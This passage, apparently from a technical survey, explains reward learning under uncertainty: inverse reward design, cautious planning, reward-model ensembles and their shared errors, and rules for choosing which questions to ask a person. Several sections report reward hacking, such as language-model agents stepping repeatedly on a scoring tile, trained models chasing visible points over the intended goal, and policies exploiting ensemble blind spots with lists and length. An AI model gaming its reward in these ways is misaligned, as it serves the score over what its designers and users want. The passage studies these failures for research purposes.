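For the robot to learn about lava, the designer has to judge behaviour on a map that contains it. In *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), the robot collects the environments it meets in use and groups them into batches. For each batch, it picks a set of candidate reward functions, and the designer says which works best in each environment. The updated posterior becomes the prior for the next batch. In the meantime the robot plans cautiously, so it can avoid lava when it first appears and learn about it later.

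The tests used 12 × 12 grids and simulated answers. With a single training environment, the robot performed nearly as well as possible after about 50 answers, but it never fully identified the intended reward. With batches of five environments and five questions per batch, it fully identified the reward after 30 answers. With ten environments per batch, a single question was enough, although the designer had to answer it ten times. When each new batch introduced new features, the robot needed about 40 answers.

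This agrees with the earlier results on using several environments to remove ambiguity. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes another approach, in which a designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment and the robot infers the one intended reward behind them. In *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the learner chose the mazes in which it watched an expert. Three well-chosen mazes revealed all the goal squares and most of the lava.

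Liampas also compared ways of being cautious. Taking the worst case over 10 or 100 sampled reward functions worked less well than subtracting the variance of the sampled rewards from their average. Even so, while the robot was still unsure of the intended reward, it gave up a lot of reward and often ignored routes that were safe and valuable.

Penalising variance can also lead a robot to choose a much worse action. Suppose an action is worth either 6 or 14 points, with equal probability. Its average is 10 and its variance is 16, so it scores 10 − 16 = −6. An action that is certain to lose 5 points scores −5, so the robot prefers it, even though the first action is better in either case. Liampas warns that with a heavy enough penalty a robot might choose a harmful action merely because it was sure how harmful the action was. A robot that considered the worst case would not make this particular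 mistake.

### Noticing that something is new

A robot that can't tell lava from dirt will apply the weight it learned for dirt to lava, with full confidence. The classifier in Lavaland caused a similar problem by giving every unfamiliar cell a familiar label. An email assistant that recorded only a message's age and whether the user had opened it would treat an unpaid invoice like any other opened message of the same age.

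More feedback may not correct such a gap. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Hadfield-Menell described simulations of a robot that learned a person's preferences from her orders and could disobey them if it expected a better result. Irrelevant extra features in the robot's model did little harm, because the robot eventually ruled them out. When the model lacked important features, the robot could be "confidently wrong", and in some cases it disobeyed her in the first round. In *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) reports that a robot with an incomplete model of a person's preferences can keep making mistakes indefinitely.

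### Knowing what the designer considered

The robot also needs to know which situations the designer had in mind. On the AXRP podcast, Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a company that builds a warehouse full of mock living rooms and adjusts its tidying robot until it behaves well in all of them. The mock rooms are then a fair record of the situations the designers considered.

An inaccurate record of what was tested can be worse than none. Suppose the robot wrongly believes that the designer tested her reward function on the map with the lava shortcut. The robot would take the shortcut under that reward function, so it assumes that she saw this and approved. If lava were worth −10, she would have preferred the detour by 16 points. With β = 1 and one reward function for each route, the chance of her writing the one that favors the shortcut would have been about one in nine million. If lava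 were worth 0, the chance would have been 98%. The robot would conclude, by odds of nearly nine million to one, that lava is harmless.

The opposite mistake is usually less dangerous. If the designer did test the robot on lava but the robot doesn't know it, the robot only takes an unnecessary detour. A designer may also have looked at some tests more carefully than others, or imagined situations she never built, and the likelihood accounts for neither. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a simpler model of what designers overlook, in which, given the intended reward, the written one doesn't depend on the environment the agent will face.

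### Caution about harmless things

Most new things are harmless, and some are valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar would also avoid a giant pot of gold. They expect that using the posterior to ask the designer questions will work better than using it only to avoid unfamiliar things.

How cautious a system should be depends on what could go wrong. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) contrasts a self-driving car that meets a strange object with a vacuuming robot that meets a strange floor pattern. The car should slow down or change lanes, whereas the vacuuming robot needs much less caution. The posterior alone doesn't distinguish these cases, because the training data are equally uninformative about both. The difference in caution has to come from the prior or from what the robot knows about the possible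 consequences.

A test in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration* (Ellis, Wigness and colleagues, 2021) shows how much can depend on the prior. A simulated ground robot learned from a person who drove it through part of a village, almost entirely on asphalt. That part had no mud, but the test routes did. The table shows the average share of each journey the robot spent in mud.

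| Method | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard inverse reinforcement learning | 31% | 17% | 90% |
| Bayesian method, uninformed prior | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Bayesian method, informed prior | 6% | 0% | 0% |

The standard method left mud at its initial weight of 0, which ranked it above grass. The Bayesian methods avoided mud on two of the three routes. On the second route, the uninformed version travelled 63% further to avoid mud, but on the third it found a slightly shorter path than the standard method.

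The Bayesian robot was supposed to give a terrain the lowest possible weight if its uncertainty about that terrain reached 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the uninformed prior, its uncertainty about mud reached only 0.98, so it used mud's average weight, −0.69. That average was negative largely because the permitted weights ran from −2 to 1. If they had run from −1 to 2, the robot might well have driven through the mud. With a lower threshold of 0.95, the uninformed version would have given mud the lowest weight, but also grass, which the driver had only tended to avoid, so the robot would have had no reason to prefer one to the other.

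*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) compares a reward function to a contract that doesn't cover every situation. People use law and custom to fill the gaps in contracts, and the paper proposes building AI systems that can do something similar. Such a system would not have to treat lava and gold alike just because the designer mentioned neither.

### Language models

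Language models contain a lot of information about lava, gold and unpaid invoices, so they might supply the prior that Lavaland's robot lacked. But researchers don't yet seem to have applied inverse reward design to a language model. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) cites the method and offers a Bayesian framework for verifying and refining language models' objectives. Other work uses language models to write rewards. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) prompts a model to turn a user's stated preference into reward code, and *RDA* (2026) treats reward design as a search for a reward function that trains a policy to follow an instruction. Both derive a reward from what the user said, whereas inverse reward design would also infer what else the user might have meant.

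One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The likelihood depends on how the system would have behaved under other objectives its designer could have written, and for a reward used in training, evaluating each alternative could require another training run. The calculation would be more practical for written instructions, because a developer can run the same model with many different prompts. The developer would still need a record of the conversations on which the original prompt was tested.

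Experiments on simple grids suggest that a model can know what to avoid and still fail to avoid it. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several 2025 models text versions of standard safety tests. The prompt contained the grid, the agent's identity and the available moves, but not the goal. GPT-5-mini correctly identified the lava and tried to go around it. When the layout changed, it sometimes misjudged where the gap was and moved towards the lava anyway. It averaged −34 points on this test, out of a maximum of about 40. A better posterior over goals would not have fixed this, because the problem was poor spatial reasoning.

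In another test, the agent was supposed to complete laps of a track but earned points for stepping on arrow tiles. GPT-5-mini stepped on and off one tile. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to, apparently because it inferred the purpose from the layout. This is close to inverse reward design, in which a robot uses the setting as evidence of what the designer wanted. But in a test of whether it would resist being switched off, the same model did well only because it mistook the interruption tile for something to collect.

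Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the visible points. The models' scores rose, but their performance on the intended goal did not improve and sometimes got worse. They soon settled on strategies that earned points and stopped exploring before they found the safe ones. The training rewarded them only for the written objective, regardless of what they knew about the purpose of the task.

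## Can disagreement among reward models show where intent is undecided?

Inverse reward design keeps a posterior over reward functions, which is manageable when a reward is a short list of weights for grass, dirt and lava. A reward model for language is a neural network with millions or billions of weights, and nobody can calculate a posterior over all of them. Researchers often train an *ensemble* of reward models instead, using the same feedback for each and changing only details such as the random starting values. They treat the spread of the models' scores on a new input as a measure of uncertainty.

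Each model in the ensemble then represents one candidate goal. Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the email user's ratings, and the dealt-with rule and the one-month rule agree on every message she rated. All five models learn to favour deleting old newsletters that she has read. For an old unpaid invoice, models that rely on age will give deletion a high score, while models that rely on whether she has dealt with the message will give it a low one. This disagreement would mark the invoice as a disambiguating case before she had given any feedback on it. But this works only if training produces both kinds of model.

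### Combining the scores

A policy is trained to maximise a single score, so the developer has to combine the members' scores. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus λ times the variance (the average squared distance of the scores from their mean). The table applies these rules, with λ = 0.5, to invented scores for deleting three messages. Keeping a message scores 0.

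| Message to delete | Members' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old newsletter, already read | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Old invoice, unpaid | 4, 4, 4, 4, −1 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Old email with a ticket for next week's flight | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The mean ranks deleting the invoice above deleting the newsletter because four high scores outweigh the negative one. Under the minimum, the assistant keeps the invoice. The variance penalty ranks deleting the invoice below deleting the newsletter, but the assistant would still delete the invoice unless λ were above 0.75. All five members make the same mistake about the ticket, which the user still needs, so none of the rules stops the assistant from deleting it.

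The minimum and the variance also make sense only if the members use a common scale. Because comparisons don't fix the absolute level of a reward, one member could score everything ten points lower than the others and so always supply the minimum. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero.

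### Training against an ensemble

A policy trained against a reward model often improves for a while and then gets worse by human standards, even though its predicted reward keeps rising. This is called *reward over-optimization*. Optimizing for high scores tends to find inputs that the reward model overrates. If only some members of an ensemble of reward models overrate an input, a cautious rule for combining their scores can remove most of the gain from exploiting it.

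Coste and colleagues tested this on language models that follow written instructions. Because human judgements are expensive, they borrowed a design from Gao and colleagues in which a large reward model, here with 7 billion parameters, labels the training comparisons in place of a human. Each ensemble contained five smaller reward models built on the same pretrained network and trained on the same data. These differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of their training data. In some experiments, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

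In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes *n* answers and returns the one with the highest score. With *n* as high as 12,500, using an ensemble improved results by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. There was no over-optimization with the minimum or the variance penalty, but there was with the mean when the labels were noisy.

Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it changes the policy and can take it much further from where it began. The cautious rules reduced over-optimization here but did not eliminate it until Coste and colleagues added a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, for straying from the starting policy. With a single reward model, the weight had to be 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. When labels were noisy, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold with training on the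 mean, but only about 20% with the variance penalty. This suggests that caution helped because training on the mean was moving the policy towards answers on which the members disagreed.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) uses a small simulation to show how much it can help to account for the reliability of reward scores. A policy divided its choices among three options, and the worst option had by far the least reliable score. A policy that ignored reliability ended up worse than its starting point, an even split, in 39% of 1,000 trials, compared with 0.15% for one that took each score's variance into account. The policy that ignored reliability may still get more reward when the scores happen to be accurate. The simulation also supplied the true variances, whereas an ensemble can only estimate them.

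### Errors that every member shares

The reward models in Coste and colleagues' ensembles all started from one pretrained network. Eisenstein and colleagues tested whether separate pretraining would make an ensemble more useful. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text each copy saw. For each task, they then fine-tuned every copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size. Two of the tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used comparisons made by people.

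The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on new comparisons similar to those they were trained on. But when picking the best of 16 answers, two models with different pretraining disagreed more than half the time. Models that shared their pretraining gave each other's top-scoring answers higher scores than separately pretrained models did, so their agreement partly reflected a shared error.

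Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge how often a chosen summary beat one from the starting model. At the largest size, summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. Averaging scores across an ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared pretraining and 90% when their pretraining differed. The judge had learned from the same comparisons as these models, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen those comparisons also favoured the ensembles, but it detected more over-optimization.

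Even the more varied ensembles shared errors, which reinforcement learning exploited. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the ensemble, about 50% of the policy's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length, while a policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which reduced the chance of factual errors. All the ensemble members scored these changes as improvements, so the problems could not be detected from disagreement among them.

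The original comparisons had slightly favoured longer summaries, which could reflect a preference for covering the important points or a preference for length. A long, rambling summary would distinguish the two, but the ensemble's members agreed about such summaries anyway. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimates it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

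### Choosing questions by disagreement

If disagreement shows which cases the feedback has left undecided, asking people about those cases should improve a reward model faster than asking about random ones. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) tested this on summaries, using reward models with 417 million parameters. A program drew 16 comparisons at random, chose the one on which the models' predictions varied most, and looked up which summary a person had preferred. It repeated this until it had 4,096 labels. Over five runs, these reward models were no more accurate than models trained on randomly chosen comparisons.

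The program measured variation between the reward models' predictions because an uncertain prediction can have two causes. If every model predicts a 50–50 split, people probably disagree or answer at random, and another label will teach the system little. If half the models predict 95% and the other half 5%, the feedback so far hasn't determined which prediction is right, and another label could.

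To test whether disagreement among an ensemble's members tracked the ensemble's error, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the data and treated its predictions as the truth. Across comparisons, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and reached 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error.

Christiano and colleagues had chosen questions in a similar way for their robots and Atari games, and it helped in around three quarters of the tasks. Gleave and Irving suspect that ensembles of language reward models do worse because their members all start from one pretrained network. Staying close to that network lets a reward model learn from few labels, but it also keeps the members alike. Their study covered only one task, and the program could choose only among existing pairs of summaries. *Random Is Hard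 to Beat*, a 2026 study, compared random selection with a method that looks for uncertain answers and then filters them by predicted reward.

Some newer systems make the members even more alike to save computing power. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) attaches several small scoring networks to one frozen language model and uses the standard deviation of their scores when choosing which preference data to collect. The networks all receive the same description of each answer, so none can consider anything that description leaves out.

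### How much does agreement prove?

Suppose the feedback fits both email rules equally well, and each of five reward models independently learns one rule or the other with equal probability. All five will agree with probability 2 × 0.5⁵ = 1/16. If the feedback had settled which rule was intended, they would always agree, so agreement is 16 times as likely when the feedback settles intent as when it leaves intent undecided.

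But a message's age may be much easier for a network to detect than whether the user has dealt with it. If each member therefore has a 90% chance of learning the one-month rule, all five agree with probability 0.59 and the likelihood ratio falls to 1.7. At 99% it is only 1.05. Fifty members would expose a 90% tendency, since they would all agree only about once in 200 times, but they would rarely expose a 99.9% tendency. An ensemble of CoinRun agents might well have agreed on running to the right.

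Disagreement can also mislead. Banerjee and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings. The models gave widely different scores to a correct answer about who created Superman, though there is little doubt about what someone asking that question wants. Such a spread can come from randomness in training or from the arbitrary level of each model's scores.

### Training the members to differ

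With an ordinary ensemble, the developer relies on chance to produce members with different goals. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, proposed training the members to differ. In their running example, every labelled photograph shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a network could classify them all perfectly by looking at either the animal or the background.

Their network has a shared body and several *heads*, small output layers that each make their own prediction. Training makes every head accurate on the labelled photographs and makes the heads' predictions as independent of one another as possible on unlabelled photographs, some of which show cows on sand or camels on grass. An optional term keeps the share of each answer in a head's predictions realistic, so that a head can't differ from the others just by labelling every photograph a camel.

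Lee and colleagues minimise the *mutual information* between heads, which measures how much one head's prediction helps to predict another's. Rewarding disagreement alone would not be enough, because a head could always predict the opposite of an animal classifier and still depend only on the animal. If all four combinations of animal and background are equally common, an animal head and a background head agree half the time, but their mutual information is 0 because neither prediction helps to predict the other. An animal head and its exact opposite have a mutual information of 1 bit, because each prediction determines the other.

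The developer then has to choose a head. The method ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads' predictions differ, and a person labels the top few. The developer keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right. A label for one cow on sand could be enough. People can sometimes choose without new labels, by checking which part of a photograph each head relies on.

The main tests used photographs in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. Lee and colleagues then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where each method was least accurate. A plain ensemble of two scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose its better member raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to rely on the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* scored 82.4%. With four labels, it did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.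 In another test, which joined images of handwritten digits to images of vehicles, one label was enough to pick the better head.

These results depend on a collection that already contains disambiguating cases, even if unlabelled, and it helps if such cases are common. In the email user's inbox, the two rules agree on 98% of messages, so two heads that learned exactly these rules would be far from independent, and the training might push them towards different rules. A folder with many old unpaid invoices and recently answered invitations would suit the method better. The method also did less well on a standard set of celebrity photographs, scoring 55.0% on the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1% on that group when its developers could use group labels to tune it.

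*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) applies a similar idea to reward models. It treats the heads of an ensemble as several valid interpretations of people's preferences, then, without retraining, gives more weight to the heads that best fit a few new labels. Suppose three of five equally weighted heads follow the one-month rule and two follow the dealt-with rule. If the email user disapproves of deleting the invoice, Bayes' rule would raise the two dealt-with heads from 40% of the weight to about 93%. The original 40% was not a good estimate of what she wanted, because it depended on how training happened to break ties.

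### A distribution instead of a score

The choice between the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty looks arbitrary, and so does the value of λ. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They treat the reward of an answer as a probability distribution, which an ensemble can approximate by giving each member's score equal probability. They then imagine an adversary who shifts probability towards the low scores but pays for every departure from the original distribution. If τ sets the price, the combined score is

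score = −τ · ln(average of exp(−r/τ))

where r is a member's score. When τ is very large, the adversary can afford no change and the result is the mean. As τ approaches 0, changes become free and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, so λ = 1/(2τ). Reinforcement learning already uses a weight for straying from the starting policy, and Hahami and colleagues suggest using that number as τ instead of tuning λ separately.

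The variance penalty can score an action lower than any member does. For the deletion in the invoice example, with scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1 and τ = 0.25, it gives 3 − 2 × 4 = −5. The full formula gives −0.6, and it can never go below the lowest score. This answers Liampas's objection that a robot might prefer a certain loss of 5 points to an action worth either 6 or 14. At the corresponding setting, τ = 0.5, the full formula values that action at about 6.3, so the robot takes it.

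Small ensembles estimate the distribution's shape poorly. With five members, even the estimated variance has a typical error of 71%, so Hahami and colleagues recommend the simpler variance formula as the default. Their account also doesn't help with errors that all the members share. All five members scored the flight ticket at 3, so it gets a 3 whatever the value of τ.

### Sampling reward models without training each one

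Gleave and Irving thought that an ensemble of thousands might measure doubt well enough, but training thousands of large networks would take an enormous amount of computation. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe a way to obtain many reward models with less computation. They train one network on a small set of comparisons, record how its weights change, and extract 200 directions that capture the main changes. Each candidate reward model is the trained network plus some mixture of these directions, so 200 numbers are enough to specify it.

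The posterior is a bell curve over those 200 numbers. After each new comparison, an extended Kalman filter (a standard algorithm for revising an estimate from noisy measurements) updates the curve without revisiting earlier answers. The system draws another 200 numbers from the curve to get another reward model.

In tests on 12 simulated control tasks, the system asked 60 questions per task and drew 100 reward models at a time. It predicted a simulated person's choices at least as well as four other methods, including a five-member ensemble, and ran about five times as fast as the ensemble. It still did best when every method used only five models. For all five methods, choosing questions by expected information gain worked at least as well as choosing them at random, which was not true of the selection rules in Gleave and Irving's experiment.

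The method therefore answers the objection about computation, at least for small networks. Zhou and Biyik used networks with two layers of 64 units in most tests and don't know whether the approach will work for the largest models. The method does less to solve the problem of the shared starting point, because every sampled model is a variation on the same trained network. A bell curve also has only one peak. If the email user wants either the dealt-with rule or the one-month rule, an accurate posterior may need two peaks, and a bell curve would either favour one rule or spread its probability over mixtures that she doesn't want.

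### What a panel cannot detect in itself

More members and better formulas do not expose a mistake that every member makes. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of why. Suppose each evaluator's score is the true quality of an answer plus a shared error and an error of its own, all independent of one another. For J evaluators,

variance of the average's error = Var(shared) + Var(own)/J

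expected disagreement = (J − 1)/J × Var(own)

The shared error does not appear in the second formula. If five evaluators each have an error variance of 1 and share none of it, their expected disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of their average is 0.2. If they share 90% of the variance, the expected disagreement falls tenfold to 0.08, while the error variance of the average rises more than fourfold to 0.92.

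Afrin and Shihab also prove that the shared error cannot be detected from the scores alone. If every evaluator overrates long answers by two points, their scores are the same as if long answers really were two points better. This proof formalizes the problem that Eisenstein and colleagues observed, and it helps explain why Gleave and Irving found disagreement to be such a poor guide to error.

Shared errors also limit the value of adding evaluators to a panel. If the errors of any two evaluators have correlation ρ, a panel of J is equivalent to J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent evaluators. At ρ = 0.5, five evaluators are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 2. In a test with real reward models, four were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

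Averaging the scores of several evaluators still helped a little. In a test on school mathematics problems, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each question. Choosing the answer with the highest mean score from five evaluators gave a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single evaluator did on average. No other way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean, but only 3% of the answers were correct, so the test could not have detected small differences between the methods.

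To find an error that the whole panel shares, the developer needs evidence from outside the panel. In mathematics, a program that checks answers can provide it. One stronger AI judge is less useful, because when it disagrees with the panel, the developer cannot tell which is wrong. Two outside judges could solve this if their mistakes were independent, but that is hard to confirm. Two judges from different model families had a rank correlation of 0.42 on the mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended requests. A program also cannot check whether the email user still needs her flight ticket, so that evidence has to come from her.

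## Which question is worth asking next?

The email user won't answer many questions, so the assistant has to choose them carefully. It could ask whether to delete a particular message, or which of two tidied inboxes she prefers. If it picks questions at random, it will mostly ask about messages on which the candidate goals agree. In Gleave and Irving's experiment, picking the questions on which an ensemble of models disagreed most did no better than picking at random. Other rules do better. Some are designed to eliminate candidate goals, others to reduce uncertainty or to improve the system's later decisions.

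### Splitting the candidates

If the user never made mistakes, the assistant could choose each question so that half of the remaining candidate goals imply one answer and half imply the other. Each answer would then eliminate half of the candidates, so ten questions would find the intended goal among 1,024.

When a goal is a set of weights in a reward function, there are infinitely many possible goals, so the system measures how much of the space of possible weights an answer would rule out. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) used this rule, called *volume removal*, to teach a simulated car from comparisons between pairs of drives. Their system designed the drives it asked about, and it learned faster than systems that did not choose their questions or could not design new ones.

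Because people make mistakes, an answer seldom rules out a candidate completely. Volume removal multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate, and counts the total lost as the volume removed. The expected loss from a question is

volume removed = 1 − Σ P(a)²

Here P(a) is the probability of answer a, averaged over the candidate goals, and the sum runs over the possible answers. With two answers, the formula reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the system considers both equally likely.

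Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, found a serious flaw in this rule. Suppose the assistant shows the user two identical inboxes and asks which she prefers. She has to choose at random, so either answer has probability 0.5 under every candidate goal and halves every candidate's probability. The question therefore scores 0.5, which Bıyık and colleagues prove is the highest possible score. But once the assistant rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, they are the same as before she answered. The researchers conclude that volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for the highest-scoring question tended to get stuck on a more useful one.

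Nearly identical options cause a similar problem. Bıyık and colleagues describe a household robot that assumes its user is equally likely to want any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. It can split this range in half by asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, but she could hardly tell the two apart.

### Questions that people can answer

Bıyık and colleagues recommend choosing the question with the largest *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about the goal. The usual measure of uncertainty is *entropy*:

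H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain answer has an entropy of 0. The information gain of a question is

information gain = H(answer) − average of H(answer | goal)

H(answer) is high when the system can't predict the person's answer. H(answer | goal) is high when the system couldn't predict her answer even if it knew her goal, usually because she would find the options hard to tell apart. The best question is therefore one whose answer the person knows but the system can't predict.

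Both email rules would delete the newsletter, so the user approves of deleting it with probability 0.95 under either one. Her answer has an entropy of 0.29 bits whether or not the assistant knows her goal, so asking about the newsletter provides no information about that goal. The rules treat the unpaid invoice differently. If the two rules start at even odds, her answer about the invoice has an entropy of 1 bit, which would fall to 0.29 if the assistant knew her goal, so asking provides 0.71 bits. Her answer moves the odds to 19 to 1, and a question about another message that the rules treat differently would then add only about 0.17 bits.

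We can compare questions about the robot's speed in the same way. Suppose the user loses one point for each metre per second between the robot's speed and the one she wants, and chooses by the Boltzmann model with β = 1. If she is offered 4.9 or 5.1 m/s, she picks the speed closer to the one she wants at most 55% of the time, so her answer gives about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 m/s also splits the range at 5 m/s, but gives about 0.76 bits. Both questions score 0.5 under volume removal.

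In all four simulated robot tasks, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning than choosing them by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues then recruited 15 people to answer questions about a simulated car and a simulated tossing robot, and 12 to answer questions about a real robot arm. For each task, each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each rule, in random order. Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they could also tell the options apart more often with the information-gain questions, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from them.

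Information gain can also help a system decide when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They prove that this is optimal, but only among plans that fix the questions in advance. Suppose the odds between the email rules are 19 to 1 and the penalty is 0.18 bits per question. Another question about a disputed message would gain only 0.17 bits on average, so the assistant stops. But her answer would have a 9.5% chance of contradicting the earlier one and returning the odds to even, and a further question would then gain 0.71 bits on average. If the assistant asks once more and continues only after a contradiction, it gains about 0.04 bits on average after penalties.

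### Information that changes no decision

Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user wants her receipts filed by shop or by date. She answers such questions correctly 99% of the time, so asking her provides 0.92 bits of information, more than asking about the invoice would. But she can easily find a receipt in the wrong folder, while an unpaid invoice may cost her a late fee.

The *value of information* takes these consequences into account. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines it as the expected utility of the system's best choice after the answer, minus that of its best choice now:

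value of information = Σ P(a) · max U(x | a) − max U(x)

Here x is one of the system's options, U(x) is that option's expected utility now, and U(x | a) is its expected utility after answer a.

Suppose the assistant loses 10 points for a mistake about the invoice and 0.1 for misfiling a receipt. At even odds, its expected loss on the invoice is 5 points if it guesses. After her answer, it will be wrong 5% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.5, so the question is worth 4.5 points. The question about receipts reduces the expected loss from 0.05 to 0.001, so it is worth 0.049 points. The table compares the three rules.

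| Question | Volume removed | Information gain | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I delete this newsletter, which both rules would delete? | 0.095 | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Which of these two identical inboxes do you prefer? | 0.5 | 0 bits | 0 points |
| Should I file receipts by shop or by date? | 0.5 | 0.92 bits | 0.05 points |
| Should I delete this unpaid invoice? | 0.5 | 0.71 bits | 4.5 points |

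Many differences between reward functions, such as those introduced by potential shaping, don't affect behaviour. In *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) therefore choose questions to distinguish only between reward functions that differ in a way that matters, such as how they rank the available behaviours. This worked better than ordinary information gain in a synthetic test, a simulated assistive robot task and a language task with real data.

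A theorem in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) shows how many questions a system can waste on preferences that are already clear. Suppose a reward function has d weights and each question tests one of them. One weight has a small value ε, and the rest are 1. The person's answers about the small weight are close to random, so the system needs about 1/ε² answers to find out which way she leans. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly asks that many questions about every weight, or d/ε² in total. A rule that moves on once a preference is clear needs only about d + 1/ε². With ten weights and ε = 0.1, the first rule needs about 1,000 questions and the second about 110, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

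In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) used the value of information to choose which questions a robot asked while it worked. The robot learned in advance how good each action would be for many possible tasks. At each step it considered pairs of actions, predicted how a person would choose between them, and calculated how much the answer would improve its next action. It asked the most valuable question if its value exceeded a threshold. In a driving simulation, it scored higher than robots that asked at random or when they were uncertain, and asked fewer questions on average. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) extends the calculation to actions, since a person may respond to an action with an informative correction.

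Myers and colleagues simplify the calculation by assuming that the robot will ask no further questions, which can make a system stop asking too soon. Once the odds between the email rules are 19 to 1, one more answer can at most bring them back to even. That wouldn't change the assistant's decision about the invoice, so the question has a value of 0. Yet two more questions are together worth about 0.43 points, because two answers against the favored rule would reverse the odds. Information gain avoids this problem because it gives the first of the two questions a value of 0.17 bits.

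### Asking for demonstrations where mistakes are likely

A system can also ask a person to show it what to do. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) study a learner that chooses the situation in which an expert will give the next demonstration. The learner tries to find a policy with low *regret*, the reward lost by not following the best policy. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means the regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

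In each state, the learner compares its current choice of action with every alternative. The choice may be at least as good as the alternative, slightly worse, or worse by at least ε(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. The learner asks for the demonstration that should provide the most information about which of these is true. If it already knows to avoid lava, it doesn't need to learn exactly how bad lava is.

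Bajgar and colleagues prove that this method will eventually find a good enough policy, even if the expert makes random mistakes. Until it does, some demonstration must provide at least a certain amount of information. The learner's initial uncertainty is finite, so dividing it by that amount gives an upper limit on the expected number of demonstrations.

The limit is too loose to be useful for planning. For a 10 × 10 grid with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9, β = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to more than a trillion demonstrations. In an experiment on a grid of that size, a variant of the method met the standard within 50 single-action demonstrations. This variant gave more weight to states that the policy visits often. The unweighted method did only about as well as a rule that tried to learn the whole reward function.

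The grid had only two possible starting points, so much of it didn't matter to the policy. On a smaller grid where the agent could start anywhere, choosing questions to learn the reward and choosing them to reduce regret gave similar results. Choosing questions for their effect on a system's decisions therefore seems to help most when much of what the system could learn wouldn't affect those decisions.

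Under an earlier rule, the agent asked for demonstrations wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested this rule on a grid with a "jail" that the agent could never leave. Every action in the jail was equally good, so the expert acted at random there, and the agent kept asking about the jail. As with the identical inboxes, the answers were unpredictable but gave no information about the goal. With either of the two rules based on information gain, the agent found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 runs.

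### When each answer takes two minutes

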